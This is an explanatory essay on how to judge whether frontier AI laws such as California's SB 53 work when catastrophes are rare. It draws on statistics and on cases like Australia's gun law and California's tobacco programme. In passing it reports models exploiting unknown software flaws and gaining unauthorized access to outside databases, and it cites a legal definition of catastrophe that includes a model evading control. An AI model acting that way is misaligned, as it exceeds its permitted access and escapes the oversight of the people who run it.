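# How to judge whether AI governance worked when harms are rare and delayed

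## What it means for an AI rule to have worked

AI governance is the laws, treaties, export controls, standards and company promises meant to steer the development and use of AI. Some of it aims to prevent catastrophes, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon, carrying out a large cyberattack on its own, or escaping the control of the company that made it. Evaluating a rule means finding out what difference it made. In most regulated fields this is routine. Road-safety researchers, for example, can count crashes before and after a new speed limit and compare the road with others that kept the old one. AI catastrophes are too rare for this method, and may come too long after a rule is adopted, so many years could pass without one whether the rule was excellent or useless.

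Some people think the existing rules reduce the risk. Others think companies would have behaved much the same without them, and a third group thinks the rules do more harm than good because of their expense and the benefits they delay. All of them are making claims about what would have happened without the rules, which nobody can observe.

### The rules

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Senate Bill 53 in September 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require standardized safety disclosures from frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and puts its heavier duties on developers with yearly revenue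 above $500 million. Those large developers must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that explains how they judge whether a model has become dangerous, which safeguards they then apply, how they protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and how they handle risks from using the model internally. With each new model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments and disclose how far outside evaluators were involved. They must also report serious incidents to the state, under terms discussed in a later section.

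Under SB 53, a risk is catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading control.

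New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act follows California's text closely and uses the same definition of catastrophic risk. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wiley. The two laws differ mostly in enforcement. Under the amended text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee large developers, who must register with it and pay its running costs. A developer that violates its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for each later violation.

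Unlike the California and New York laws, Illinois's SB 315, enacted in July 2026, requires developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law takes effect in January 2027, but the framework and audit duties don't start until January 1, 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). So in December 2026 only one of the three state laws is binding, and it has been for eleven months.

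The European Union's AI Act has regulated general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce those rules a year later. A code of practice explains how companies can comply. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine such schemes by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), finds that the European rules cover more models, more kinds of risk and more kinds of harm than any American state law. They apply to large-scale manipulation, violations of rights, disruption of infrastructure and environmental damage.

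Voluntary commitments are older than any of these duties. Twenty leading companies have signed the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024, promising to assess severe risks, reduce them and publish how they do it. In June 2026 the White House added a voluntary scheme for companies to give the federal government access to models before release. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has testing agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

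Chip export controls are meant to limit what a rival can build, whereas the other rules govern how developers behave. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them, though it has both tightened and loosened the terms over time. Because the two kinds of rule have different targets, evidence that one worked is weak evidence about the other.

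A draft federal bill reported in September would put a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). If Congress passed something like it, the state laws could lose their force before anyone had learned whether they worked.

### Effects and counterfactuals

Evaluators call an AI rule or similar measure an intervention. The counterfactual is what would have happened without the intervention, and the effect is the difference between that and what did happen. The effect can also be a difference in how likely an outcome was.

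Comparing the risk before and after a rule is a poor way to judge whether the rule worked. Suppose the chance of an AI disaster is 1% in the year before a rule and 3% in the year after. If models grew so much more capable that the chance would have reached 4% without the rule, the rule cut the risk by a quarter even though the risk rose. Growing capability is a confounder here, meaning something other than the rule that affects the outcome and changed at the same time.

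*Trust but Verify*, a 2026 report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes how, in the year after SB 53 passed, models found and exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorized access to outside databases. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, who wrote it, expect such incidents to become more frequent as capabilities improve. A rise after the law passed would count against SB 53 only if incidents would have risen less without it. Confounders can also make a law look better than it is, for example if it takes effect in the same year that companies tighten their safeguards because large customers insist on it.

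Evaluators usually start with a base rate, which is how often a kind of event happens per year, or per unit of activity, before a new rule. Road deaths have a base rate, but the catastrophes defined in SB 53 have no long run of past cases, so any base rate for them rests on modelling or judgment. Evaluators must also consider the lag between a rule taking effect and its effect on harm becoming visible. That lag may be months for a speed limit, but nobody knows how long it is for an AI law, and it could be longer than the law stays in force.

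This is why it is important to distinguish harm that occurred from risk that a rule lowered. If a rule cuts the yearly chance of disaster from 2% to 1%, then out of a hundred such years, about 98 would have passed quietly without the rule. In about one, disaster strikes despite the rule. In about one more, the rule prevents a disaster, but the people living through that year cannot tell it from the 98 quiet ones. The rule worked in all hundred years, including the one with the disaster, because it halved the risk in each, even though it changed the outcome in only about one.

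Nobody can measure a probability such as 2% directly, as they can a temperature, and nobody can check it if the event never happens. A claim that a rule lowered the risk is therefore only as good as the reasoning behind the estimate. This does not justify judging the rule by the harm that occurred instead, because by that standard every rule against a rare disaster would count as a success until the disaster happened.

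### From rule to harm

An AI rule affects harm only indirectly. If the rule has any effect, it changes what companies do. That in turn changes the hazards, meaning the conditions that could lead to harm, and a hazard occasionally causes it.

Biological weapons illustrate each step from rule to harm. SB 53 requires a large developer to write down how it decides whether a model could give expert-level help with such a weapon and what safeguards it will apply if so, and then to follow what it wrote. In response, a company might test a model before release and, after a bad result, add filters or hold the model back. The hazard is a widely available model that would help somebody make a pathogen. The harm is an outbreak, and whether one occurs also depends on the attacker's skill, the police and the hospitals, which SB 53 does not cover.

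The chain gives four questions to ask of any AI rule:

1. Was the rule carried out?
2. Did it change behaviour?
3. Did it lower risk?
4. Was it worth its cost?

On the first question, *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a brief by the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, which leaves enforcement to press reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of California's attorney general. Illinois's audits are meant to fill that gap, but they can answer only the first question, because a company that fully follows its framework might have done the same without the law.

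In SB 53's opening findings, California's legislature states that the major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry practice. CSIS reports that, across the states, the most demanding bills failed while modest ones that mirror what companies already do became law. Governor Newsom vetoed the best known of the demanding bills, SB 1047, in 2024. The rules now available to study therefore tend to be those that required the least change in behaviour, so high compliance with them is weak evidence that they had an effect.

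A good reply is that a legal duty may still improve the laggards' reporting, even if it doesn't change the leaders', since according to the same findings not every developer's reporting was consistent or sufficient. The duty may also keep the leaders from cutting back, because when a competitor pulls ahead, a company can drop a promise more easily than a legal duty. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. If the reply is right, SB 53's effect on behaviour would be small today and grow as voluntary practice declined, and an evaluation in its first year would find almost no effect.

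A rule can change developers' behaviour without lowering risk. A developer can publish a framework and follow it, but still have set its danger threshold in the wrong place. The danger can also come from a company the law doesn't cover. According to SB 53's findings, models from smaller developers may pose catastrophic risk in future and may need further legislation. A rule might even raise risk slightly if it moves safety staff from testing to paperwork.

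The fourth question is whether any risk reduction was worth what it cost. For a disaster that causes $1 billion in damage, the threshold in SB 53, cutting the yearly chance by one percentage point saves an average of $10 million a year, not counting the value of lives saved. The same cut would be worth far more for a much larger disaster. Some costs are easy to find, such as fees, staff time and New York's charge for its new office. Others, like the benefits, are hard to measure because they depend on what would have happened without the rule. For example, a useful product may have come out six months late, or never. Break-even analysis, which a later section covers, calculates how large a risk reduction would have to be to justify a given cost.

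Much of the disagreement over AI rules comes from people answering these questions differently. Those who think the rules do little usually answer no to the second or third question. Someone who thinks the rules are too burdensome can answer yes to the first three and still oppose them.

### Why the best indicator fails

The standard advice on evaluation is to measure final outcomes. In *Evaluating Regulatory Performance*, a general framework for judging regulations, Coglianese (2023) recommends using an indicator that measures an outcome people care about, and says the best indicators will almost always measure the ultimate problem the rule was meant to solve. Coglianese also recommends a research design that imitates a laboratory experiment as closely as possible, so that the evaluator can separate the rule's effects, intended and unintended, from those of confounders.

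The advice is sound because early measures mislead. In a neighbouring field, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, reviewed studies of AI tools in the UK public sector. Most of the studies measured time or money saved but not whether services improved, Markson (2026) reports in *Public sector AI productivity claims 'require more robust evidence'*. Evaluators of AI rules are also tempted to measure whatever is easy to count, such as frameworks published or forms filed. An early measure used in place of the harm that matters is called a surrogate outcome.

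When catastrophes are rare, however, counting them can't show whether a rule worked. The count is zero under a good rule and very probably zero under a bad one, and it changes only when a disaster happens. An experiment would need many companies, some under the rule and some not, but only a handful train frontier models, and they sell the same models everywhere. Davis Wright Tremaine's lawyers think the three state laws already amount to a national standard in practice, and *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (Dunne, 2026) describes what looks like a deliberately coordinated set. Evaluators will therefore have hardly any American frontier developers outside the rules to use as a comparison.

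It is not obvious what problem AI rules are ultimately meant to solve. California's SB 53 refers to catastrophe throughout, but its stated intent is "to create more transparency", and it leaves safety to depend partly on developers' care. It could succeed as a disclosure law within a year or two, which researchers could show by reading companies' websites, but whether it protects against catastrophe may take decades to assess. The European rules target a wider set of harms, so the same events could count as a success for California's law and a failure for the EU's.

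Coglianese accepts that the choice of indicator also depends on what data exist, so evaluators can measure something that comes before the harm itself. Hazards are easier to observe than catastrophes, company behaviour is easier still, and compliance is easiest of all. But each step away from harm adds an assumption about cause and effect. Someone who measures compliance has to assume both that the rule changed behaviour and that the change made the world safer.

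Singer, Ziosi and colleagues say policymakers face an "evidence dilemma". AI changes so fast that acting early risks entrenching policies that do not work, while waiting could leave society exposed to serious harm. They think SB 53 partly resolves this dilemma because it generates evidence for later policy. Companies design their own safeguards and disclose the reasoning behind them, and public bodies check the claims. This "trust but verify" approach comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom commissioned after vetoing SB 1047.

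SB 53 will supply much more evidence about AI's risks than about the law's effect on them. From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must report each year on the incidents it has reviewed, but only in anonymized and aggregated form. New York's equivalent reports begin in 2028. Both states exempt the underlying incident reports from their public records laws. A researcher may learn roughly how many serious incidents were reported to the state in a year, but not which companies had them or what those companies would have done without the law.

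## What a record without catastrophes can show

If no catastrophe happens in the years after an AI law takes effect, that is some evidence that the law works, because a lower risk makes years without a catastrophe more likely. To see how much evidence it is, suppose the law halves the chance of a catastrophe, from 1% a year to 0.5%. These figures are invented, but assuming a known effect lets us calculate how long an evaluator would need to detect it.

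### The rule of three

Surgeons face the same problem when they have performed a new operation many times and no patient has died. That record rules out a huge risk, but not a small one. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends calculating the highest risk that fits such a record by dividing 3 by the number of operations. After 100 operations without a death, the answer is 3%.

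The formula is easy to derive. If the chance of a catastrophe is p each year, and one year doesn't affect the next, the chance of n quiet years in a row is (1 − p)^n. For small p this is very close to e^(−pn). The next step is to find the p at which so quiet a record would have only a 5% chance of happening:

e^(−pn) = 0.05, so pn = 2.996, so p ≈ 3/n

When n years pass without a catastrophe, statisticians treat 3/n as a 95% upper bound on the yearly risk. If the risk were any higher, there would be less than a one in twenty chance of going n years without a catastrophe.

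The approximation 3/n, which gives a 95% upper bound on the yearly chance of catastrophe after n quiet years, is good when n is above 30. For ten quiet years it gives 30%, and the exact figure is 26%, so a quiet decade can't exclude a one-in-four chance of catastrophe every year. If SB 53's first eleven months counted as quiet, the bound would be a little over three catastrophes a year. Lowering the bound to 1% would take 300 quiet years, and lowering it to 0.5% would take 600.

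The bound depends only on the length of the record. A useless rule gets a bound of 10% after 30 years without a catastrophe, while an excellent rule gets 100% after three. For similar reasons, *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns against using the rule of three to compare interventions, since the resulting assessments can be incoherent.

A bound is also a poor guide to the most likely risk. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that analysts should instead state what they believed beforehand, their "prior", and update it with the record. They can't avoid choosing a prior by claiming ignorance, because different priors meant to express ignorance lead to different estimates. When the record is only ten quiet years, the estimate depends mostly on the prior. Two standard priors meant to express ignorance give about 8% and 5% a year, while someone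 who began with an estimate of 1%, held as firmly as if it rested on one catastrophe in a century, would end at 0.9%.

### How far ten quiet years should move anyone

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under another. If the rule halves the 1% annual risk, the probability of ten years without a catastrophe is 95.1%, compared with 90.4% if it does nothing. The ratio is about 1.05, or e^0.05, where 0.05 is the expected number of catastrophes the rule would prevent in a decade. Someone who thought it equally likely that the rule worked or did nothing should move from 50% to 51% confidence that it worked after a decade without a catastrophe, and to 62% after a century without one.

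A catastrophe is much stronger evidence. It is twice as likely in any year if the rule does nothing as it is if the rule works, so it halves the odds that the rule works, and it would take about 140 quiet years to restore those odds. Still, one catastrophe in the first decade would lower the same person's confidence that the rule works only from 50% to about 34%. Neither a quiet decade nor a catastrophe should settle whether the rule works.

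Some of those who think AI rules do little also think the danger was never large. Suppose they put the yearly risk at 0.01%, with or without the rule. They would have given ten quiet years a 99.9% probability, so the quiet decade favours their view over that of the rule's supporters, again by a ratio of about 1.05. The same record therefore supports the rule against the view that it fails to contain a real danger, but not against the view that there was little danger to contain.

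Most evaluations use a conventional significance test instead, which compares the number of events before and after a rule. Such a test needs adequate statistical power, meaning the chance that a study will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Researchers usually aim for 80%, while accepting a 5% chance of a false alarm. For two periods of equal length, a standard approximation gives the years required on each side:

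years = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.01 + 0.005) / (0.01 − 0.005)² ≈ 4,700

The 1.96 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The sum of the two yearly risks measures the random noise, and their squared difference measures the effect. The "before" period alone would have to begin around the time of the first Egyptian pyramids, and the whole study would include about 70 catastrophes on average.

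The same formula explains why road-safety research works. If crashes happen 100 times a year, researchers could detect a halving with less than six months of data on each side of the change. The time needed is inversely proportional to how often the event happens.

### Australia's 1996 gun law

Mass shootings in Australia are rare, but much more common than an event with a 1% yearly risk, so they make a good test of these methods. In April 1996 a gunman killed 35 people at Port Arthur in Tasmania. Australia's governments responded with the National Firearms Agreement, which banned civilians from owning semi-automatic rifles and pump-action shotguns and required registration and locked storage. Owners gave up more than a million guns, perhaps a third of the private stock, according to the University of Sydney's *Gun laws stopped mass shootings in Australia* (2018). In the 18 years up to and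 including Port Arthur, Australia had 13 shootings that killed at least five people besides the gunman. It had none in the next 10.5 years.

The simplest calculation assumes the old rate is known exactly. Thirteen shootings in 18 years is 0.72 a year, so we would expect 7.6 in the next 10.5 years. If shootings occur independently at a constant rate (a Poisson process), the chance of seeing none is e^(−7.6), or about 1 in 2,000.

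But 13 events are too few to estimate a rate precisely. The true rate might have been lower, and the 18 years might have had more shootings than usual by chance. We can allow for this by taking the total of 13 shootings as given and assuming that the rate never changed over the whole 28.5 years. Each shooting then had an 18 in 28.5 chance, or 63%, of falling in the earlier period. The chance that all 13 did so is 0.63 to the 13th power, or about 1 in 400. The evidence is five times weaker than the simple calculation suggested, but still strong.

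By 2018 the quiet period had lasted 22 years, and Simon Chapman, a public health researcher at the University of Sydney, repeated the analysis with colleagues. *Poisson point processes, mass shootings and clumping* (2019), a post on the statistics blog Free Range Stats, reworks their test step by step. There were 13 shootings in the first 210 months and none in the next 260, while a constant rate would predict 5.8 and 7.2. Chapman's team compared a model with a single rate to one with a separate rate for each period. They found that a contrast this sharp would arise by chance about once in 200,000 times if the rate had stayed constant. The simpler method that gave 1 in 400 gives about 1 in 35,000 on the longer record. The result therefore depends heavily on the choice of test, although both probabilities are tiny.

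The figure is the chance of a record this extreme if the rate of shootings had stayed the same. The university's announcement wrongly described it as the odds that the absence of shootings was due to chance. Even proof that the rate fell would not show that the law caused the fall.

Two more shootings have since met the definition. In 2018, a shooting at Osmington, Western Australia, killed six members of a family. On December 14, 2025, a gun attack on a Hanukkah celebration at Sydney's Bondi Beach killed 15 people and wounded 40 (The Irish Times, *Bondi Beach survivors ‘still suffer high degrees of trauma’*, 2026). With both included and the record extended to the present, the simple method gives about 1 in 10,000. The rate has fallen from one every 16 months to one every 15 years. The Bondi attack was a terrible failure of prevention, but it barely weakens the statistical evidence that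 mass shootings became rarer.

The choice of baseline is a much bigger weakness. In The Conversation's *Regulating people, not just guns, might explain Australia’s decline in mass shootings*, the researcher Samara McPhedran counts shootings with four or more deaths, starting in 1964. This also gives 13 cases, but not the same ones. Nine fell between 1987 and 1996 and one in 2014, which leaves three in the 23 years before 1987. McPhedran suggests that the bad decade may have been an anomaly and the quiet after it a return to normal. At the pre-1987 rate, the chance of an 18-year gap like the one after Port Arthur is roughly 1 in 10. The chance that luck alone would produce such a gap therefore ranges from one in thousands to roughly 1 in 10, depending on which years count as normal.

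Chapman's team tested whether the earlier shootings came in clusters, as they would if one inspired the next. The strongest cluster was four shootings within seven months. After correcting for the many window lengths searched, the team found that a cluster this strong would arise by chance 9.5% of the time. That is too often to conclude that the shootings were linked, but with only 13 events the test could easily miss real copying.

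Critics also object to the definition. In *A critical Response to "How firearm legislation impacts firearm mortality"*, Langmann (2025) says that most researchers use four deaths, and counts four further mass shootings since Chapman's studies. Langmann adds that six of the original 13 were sprees in which the gunman shot two or three people at a time. In *Australia's 1996 gun law reforms halted mass shootings for 22 years*, Chapman and colleagues answer similar points from the American criminologist Gary Kleck, accusing him of redefining mass shootings to reject their conclusion. An evaluator can avoid this dispute by fixing the definition before seeing the data. SB 53 makes this easier because the statute already defines a catastrophe.

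Langmann says that five of the seven shootings that weren't sprees involved types of gun that the law left legal. If so, the ban could hardly have prevented similar attacks. McPhedran credits licensing instead, because many earlier offenders had records of violence and would fail today's checks. Chapman disputes the facts behind this, listing ten attacks by people with no history of violence in a blog post written after Bondi, *“Decent law abiding shooters” pose no public risk* (2026). One of the Bondi gunmen held a licence and six registered guns. The stricter licensing rules were also part of the 1996 agreement, and a before-and-after count can't separate the effects of measures that began together. Even if McPhedran is right, the agreement worked, though through a different part of it than its admirers usually praise.

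Comparing Australia with other countries can help check whether its mass shootings would have declined anyway. McPhedran and Jeanine Baker compared it with New Zealand in a 2011 study, which gun-rights advocates such as the blog Gun Watch (2013) took up. New Zealand had kept semi-automatic rifles legal and had also gone more than a decade without a mass shooting, until the Christchurch attack of 2019. In the reply to Kleck, Chapman and colleagues call a comparison with one chosen country weak, because laws and cultures differ in too many ways. They prefer to compare a country with its own past, but then anything else that changed in Australia in the same years could also explain the decline.

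Langmann (2023), in *Mass homicide by firearm in Canada*, notes that Britain had five mass shootings in the 37 years before it banned semi-automatic rifles and four in the 36 years after. The difference isn't statistically significant, but at that base rate a study would need about 350 years on each side of the ban to detect a halving, so the British record is almost no evidence against an effect. Canada has more data because Langmann counts any homicide with three or more victims, which gives 144 by firearm between 1974 and 2020. These didn't fall significantly relative to mass homicides by other means after any of three rounds of gun laws, but the estimates were still very uncertain. For the 1994 laws, the estimated immediate change in firearm incidents relative to the others ranged from a 94% fall to more than a doubling.

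Ordinary gun deaths are common enough to measure well, but it is hard to separate the law's effect on them from other causes. An earlier study by Chapman's team, which Macquarie University summarised in 2016, found that the yearly decline in firearm deaths sped up from 3% to 5% after the law. But suicides and homicides without guns, which had been rising, began to fall at the same time. Their trend changed even more than the trend in gun deaths, so the team could not say whether the law was responsible. The next section describes a synthetic-control study of the buyback that tries to deal with this problem.

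### The peace since 1945

Wars between states pose a similar puzzle over a longer period. Many scholars credit democracy, trade or international institutions with the "long peace" since the Second World War. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) tests whether there is a change to explain, using 95 wars that began between 1823 and 2003. Clauset defines a large war as one in the deadliest quarter, with at least 26,625 battle deaths. There were 19 large wars from 1823 to 1939, or one every 6.2 years, and five from 1940 to 2003, or one every 12.8 years. The rate roughly halved, as in the example of the AI rule, but from a starting rate 16 times as high.

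Clauset then modelled a world in which nothing had changed, keeping the wars' historical start dates but drawing each war's size at random from the whole record. In 62% of these simulated histories, a stretch of 64 years or more had no more than five large wars. So a peace like the one since 1945 is quite normal in a world that has not become more peaceful.

Clauset extended both the simulations and the slower post-war rate into the future to find out how long the peace must last to count as a real change. The post-war pattern would need to hold for another 100 to 140 years, according to the University of Colorado Boulder's *Nothing unusual about 'the long peace' since WWII* (2018). Even if no large war had followed 2003, that period would be only a few decades shorter.

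The university quotes Clauset as concluding that peace efforts "have not changed the frequency of war". That conclusion is too strong, since a test that needs another century of data can't show that nothing has changed. In a later paper, Clauset more carefully allows that the underlying risk may have changed, though not dramatically.

Other statisticians do find a change. *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths* (Fagan, Knight and colleagues, 2019) estimates the dates from the data and finds shifts around the 1830s, 1910, 1950 and 1994. *Statistical sightings of better angels* (Nygård, Hjort and Cunen, 2020) also puts the most likely break at 1950. An earlier version of that work put it at 1965, during the Vietnam War, but Cunen did not regard that date as "bomb-proof", according to *The Long Peace Most Likely Began during the Vietnam War* (Røsjø, 2018). These analyses can find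 more than Clauset's because they use how deadly each war was, while his test only counts wars above a threshold. Clauset accepts the general point, and told Nautilus in *Why Our Postwar Long Peace Is Fragile* that a model with details of who fought, where and why might shorten the wait.

For someone evaluating a policy, the disagreement over dates matters as much as whether there was a change. A break in 1945 could be attributed to the founding of the United Nations, and one in 1965 to public revulsion at a televised war. An analyst free to choose the date can usually find a plausible cause close to it. The date of an AI law is fixed in advance, so the analyst doesn't have that freedom, but there are still too few events.

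### More exposure

A record can be measured in flights or miles as well as in years. An airline can learn more in a year from a thousand aircraft than from ten, if each flight is a separate chance for something to go wrong. Driverless cars show how much this can help. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculated how far such cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. Human drivers in the United States were involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that driverless cars were no worse would take 275 million miles without a death. A test fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, would need about twelve and a half years.

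Commercial fleets then grew far beyond that. In 2025 researchers at Waymo, the largest American operator, published results for 56.7 million miles without a human driver. At the human rate, only about 0.6 deaths would be expected over that distance, so we can learn very little about fatal crashes from it. Serious injuries are more common, and the researchers found 85% fewer crashes that caused them than their benchmark for human drivers on comparable roads. Studying more miles and counting a less extreme outcome gave an answer within a few years. Extending that answer to deaths assumes that whatever prevents serious injuries also prevents deaths, which is plausible for cars because both come from the same kinds of crash.

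People send AI models enormous numbers of requests, and the results can show whether a safeguard reduces common failures, such as giving forbidden instructions to ordinary users. They are much less useful for judging the risk of catastrophes. If a model has a hidden flaw, the flaw is present in every conversation with it, so a million conversations are not a million independent tests for that flaw. Most users also have no wish to build a weapon, so their conversations reveal little about what a skilled attacker could do. The relevant sample size may be the number of capable attackers who try, or the number of new frontier models, and both are small. Near misses, which a later section covers, are another source of events to study.

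### Laws that follow disasters

Governments adopt many rules just after a disaster, but the calculations so far assume that the timing is arbitrary. *Mass shootings and firearm control* (2020) notes that Britain, Canada and Australia all tightened their gun laws after particular massacres. New South Wales promised a gun buyback starting in November 2026 in response to the Bondi attack, as CNA's *Australian state to start gun buyback spurred by Bondi attack* (2026) reported.

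A law passed in response to a catastrophe tends to look effective even if it does nothing. Suppose the risk of a catastrophe is a constant 1% a year, and a legislature acts only after one has happened. An evaluator compares the ten years up to and including the catastrophe with the ten years after it. The first decade always contains a catastrophe, while the second has a 90% chance of containing none, so a law that has no effect will appear to have worked nine times in ten. This is regression to the mean, the tendency for a more ordinary period to follow an unusually bad one.

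A partial remedy is to leave out the event that prompted the law. Without Port Arthur, the 1 in 400 figure for Australia becomes about 1 in 250, so that single event does not explain the result. But governments may respond to a run of disasters, which makes the entire baseline suspect. Chapman and colleagues say that "a surge of mass fatal shootings" led to the 1996 reforms, which gives some support to McPhedran's argument that the decade was abnormal. The best remedy is a longer baseline, if the older records are reliable and the world has not changed too much since.

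This problem would affect an emergency law passed after an AI catastrophe, but it does not yet affect the laws in California, New York and Illinois, because those states legislated without waiting for one.

### A danger that grows

Rising AI capability distorts the comparison in the other direction. Suppose the risk of a catastrophe was 1% a year for the decade before a rule, and would then have grown by 20% a year without it. Even if the rule keeps the risk at half that level, the expected number of catastrophes rises from 0.10 in the decade before the rule to about 0.16 in the decade after.

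If the decade after the rule still passes without a catastrophe, the growing danger makes that record slightly stronger evidence that the rule worked. The likelihood ratio in favour of the rule rises from 1.05 to about 1.17, because there was more risk for the rule to remove. But to use the higher ratio, an evaluator has to know how fast the danger would have grown without the rule. Someone who expected AI to become much more dangerous, and then saw ten years without a catastrophe, could just as reasonably conclude that the expectation was wrong.

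### Catastrophes that leave no observers

The most extreme catastrophes would leave nobody to record them. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom called the resulting bias the "anthropic shadow" in a 2010 paper about threats such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes. If a large enough disaster in the recent past would have prevented people from existing today, they will find no such disaster in the record, however dangerous the world is. The three researchers concluded that risk estimates based on the record will be too low, and that the bias is worst for the most destructive events.

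The philosopher Teruji Thomas rejects this conclusion in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024). A simple example shows one reason to reject it. Imagine many planets, half with a 1% yearly risk of extinction and half with a 50% risk. After ten years, about 90% of the safer planets still have inhabitants, but only 0.1% of the dangerous ones do. All the survivors see a perfect record, and nearly all of them live on the safer planets, so they are right to take their survival as evidence of safety. Defenders of the anthropic shadow reply that survivors could not have observed anything else, so the observation is not evidence of anything. The two sides disagree about whether to count one's own existence as evidence or assume it from the start.

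The dispute over the anthropic shadow matters little for AI rules. A catastrophe as SB 53 defines it could kill 50 people and leave billions alive to observe it, so the shadow would matter only for rules aimed at preventing human extinction. Even if such a rule halved a 1% yearly risk, the two sides would disagree only about whether ten years of survival give a likelihood ratio of 1.00 or 1.05 in favor of the rule having worked.

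## Comparing places with and without the rule

Researchers can't use one country's record alone to separate a law's effect from the effects of everything else that changed in the same years. This is one reason the argument over Australia's mass shootings remains unsettled. Researchers can make progress if they find a second place that went through the same changes without the law. This approach has produced good evidence about cigarettes, guns and investment. It is much harder to use on frontier AI, because the same companies sell the same models nearly everywhere.

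### Difference-in-differences

Suppose a state passes a law against fraud committed with AI, and its neighbour does not. In the year before the law, police record 100 cases in the first state and 80 in the neighbour. In the year after, they record 150 and 160. Cases rose by half in the state with the law, so a before-and-after comparison suggests that it failed. But cases in the neighbouring state rose by 80. If they would also have risen by 80 in the first state, it would have had 180 cases without the law, 30 more than it did:

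effect = (150 − 100) − (160 − 80) = −30

Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It removes the influence of lasting differences between the states, such as population, and of changes that affect both equally, such as better AI models. It relies on the parallel-trends assumption that cases would have changed by the same amount in both states if neither had passed the law. Researchers can't observe that, so they check whether cases in the two states followed similar trends before the law. If they did, the assumption is more plausible, but something else could still have affected one state more than the other in the year the law began.

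The answer also depends on how the researcher measures change. Cases in the neighbouring state doubled. If cases in the first state would also have doubled without the law, that state would have had 200, so the law prevented 50 cases instead of 30.

Without a comparison, people can use the same data to argue for or against a rule. S&P Global (2026) reports that EU-based private equity and venture capital firms invested 83.3% more in local AI companies in 2025 than in 2024, while the number of deals fell from 438 to 392. A defender of the EU's AI Act could cite the rise in investment, and a critic could cite the fall in deals. Neither figure is evidence about the Act until someone estimates what investors would have done without it.

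### California's cigarettes

In November 1988 Californians voted for Proposition 99, which raised the cigarette tax by 25 cents a pack and paid for anti-smoking campaigns. Annual sales averaged 116.0 packs a person from 1970 to 1988 and 60.4 from 1989 to 2000, according to the statistics tutorial *Six Ways to Evaluate a Policy using R*. That 48% fall overstates the programme's effect, because smoking was declining across the country.

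Difference-in-differences doesn't solve the problem, because cigarette sales in California and the rest of the country were not following parallel trends before the programme. Sales per person were similar in the early 1970s, but by 1988 they were 27% higher in the rest of the country. This drift began a decade before the programme, so a simple comparison would count part of it as the programme's effect.

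Abadie, Diamond and Hainmueller, in *Synthetic Control Methods for Comparative Case Studies* (2010), dealt with this by building an artificial California out of other states. A synthetic control is a weighted average of untreated places, chosen to match the treated place before the rule. They built and tested theirs in four steps:

1. They chose a "donor pool" of states that could go into the average. They left out four states that had started their own tobacco programmes, seven that had raised cigarette taxes by at least 50 cents, and the District of Columbia. That left 38.
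2. They gave each state a weight of zero or more, with the weights adding up to one. A computer searched for the weights that brought the average closest to California before 1989, mainly on past cigarette sales, but also on prices, income, beer drinking and the share of young people. The best match was 33% Utah, 23% Nevada, 20% Montana, 16% Colorado and 7% Connecticut.
3. They subtracted the synthetic state's sales from California's in each year after the programme began. If Y is sales per person and w is a state's weight, the estimated effect in year t is Y(California, t) − Σ w(j) × Y(j, t), where the sum runs over the donor states j.
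4. They repeated the whole exercise for each of the 38 donor states, pretending that it had adopted the programme in 1988. These are placebo tests, and they reveal how large a gap can appear when there was no programme at all.

The synthetic state closely matched California. In 1988 Californians bought 90.1 packs of cigarettes each, compared with 91.6 in the synthetic state and 114.2 in the average donor state. By 2000 sales in California were about 26 packs a person lower than in the synthetic state. The gap averaged almost 20 packs over the twelve years, a reduction of about 25%. The before-and-after comparison gives a drop of 56 packs, nearly three times that average.

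The method can handle trends that aren't parallel because it has a long record to match. If a mixture of other states matches California's cigarette sales through 19 years of changing prices and attitudes, the same hidden causes probably affect smoking in both. That reasoning fails when the record is short or the match is poor. New Hampshire, for example, sold more cigarettes per person than any other state in the pool, so no average of the others could match it.

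Some placebo states matched badly from the start, so Abadie and colleagues compared each state's gap after 1988 with its gap before. They averaged the squares of the yearly gaps in each period and divided the later average by the earlier one. California's ratio was about 130, the highest of any state. If the programme had had no effect, and each of the 39 states had been equally likely to have the highest ratio, the chance of it being California would have been 1/39, or 2.6%.

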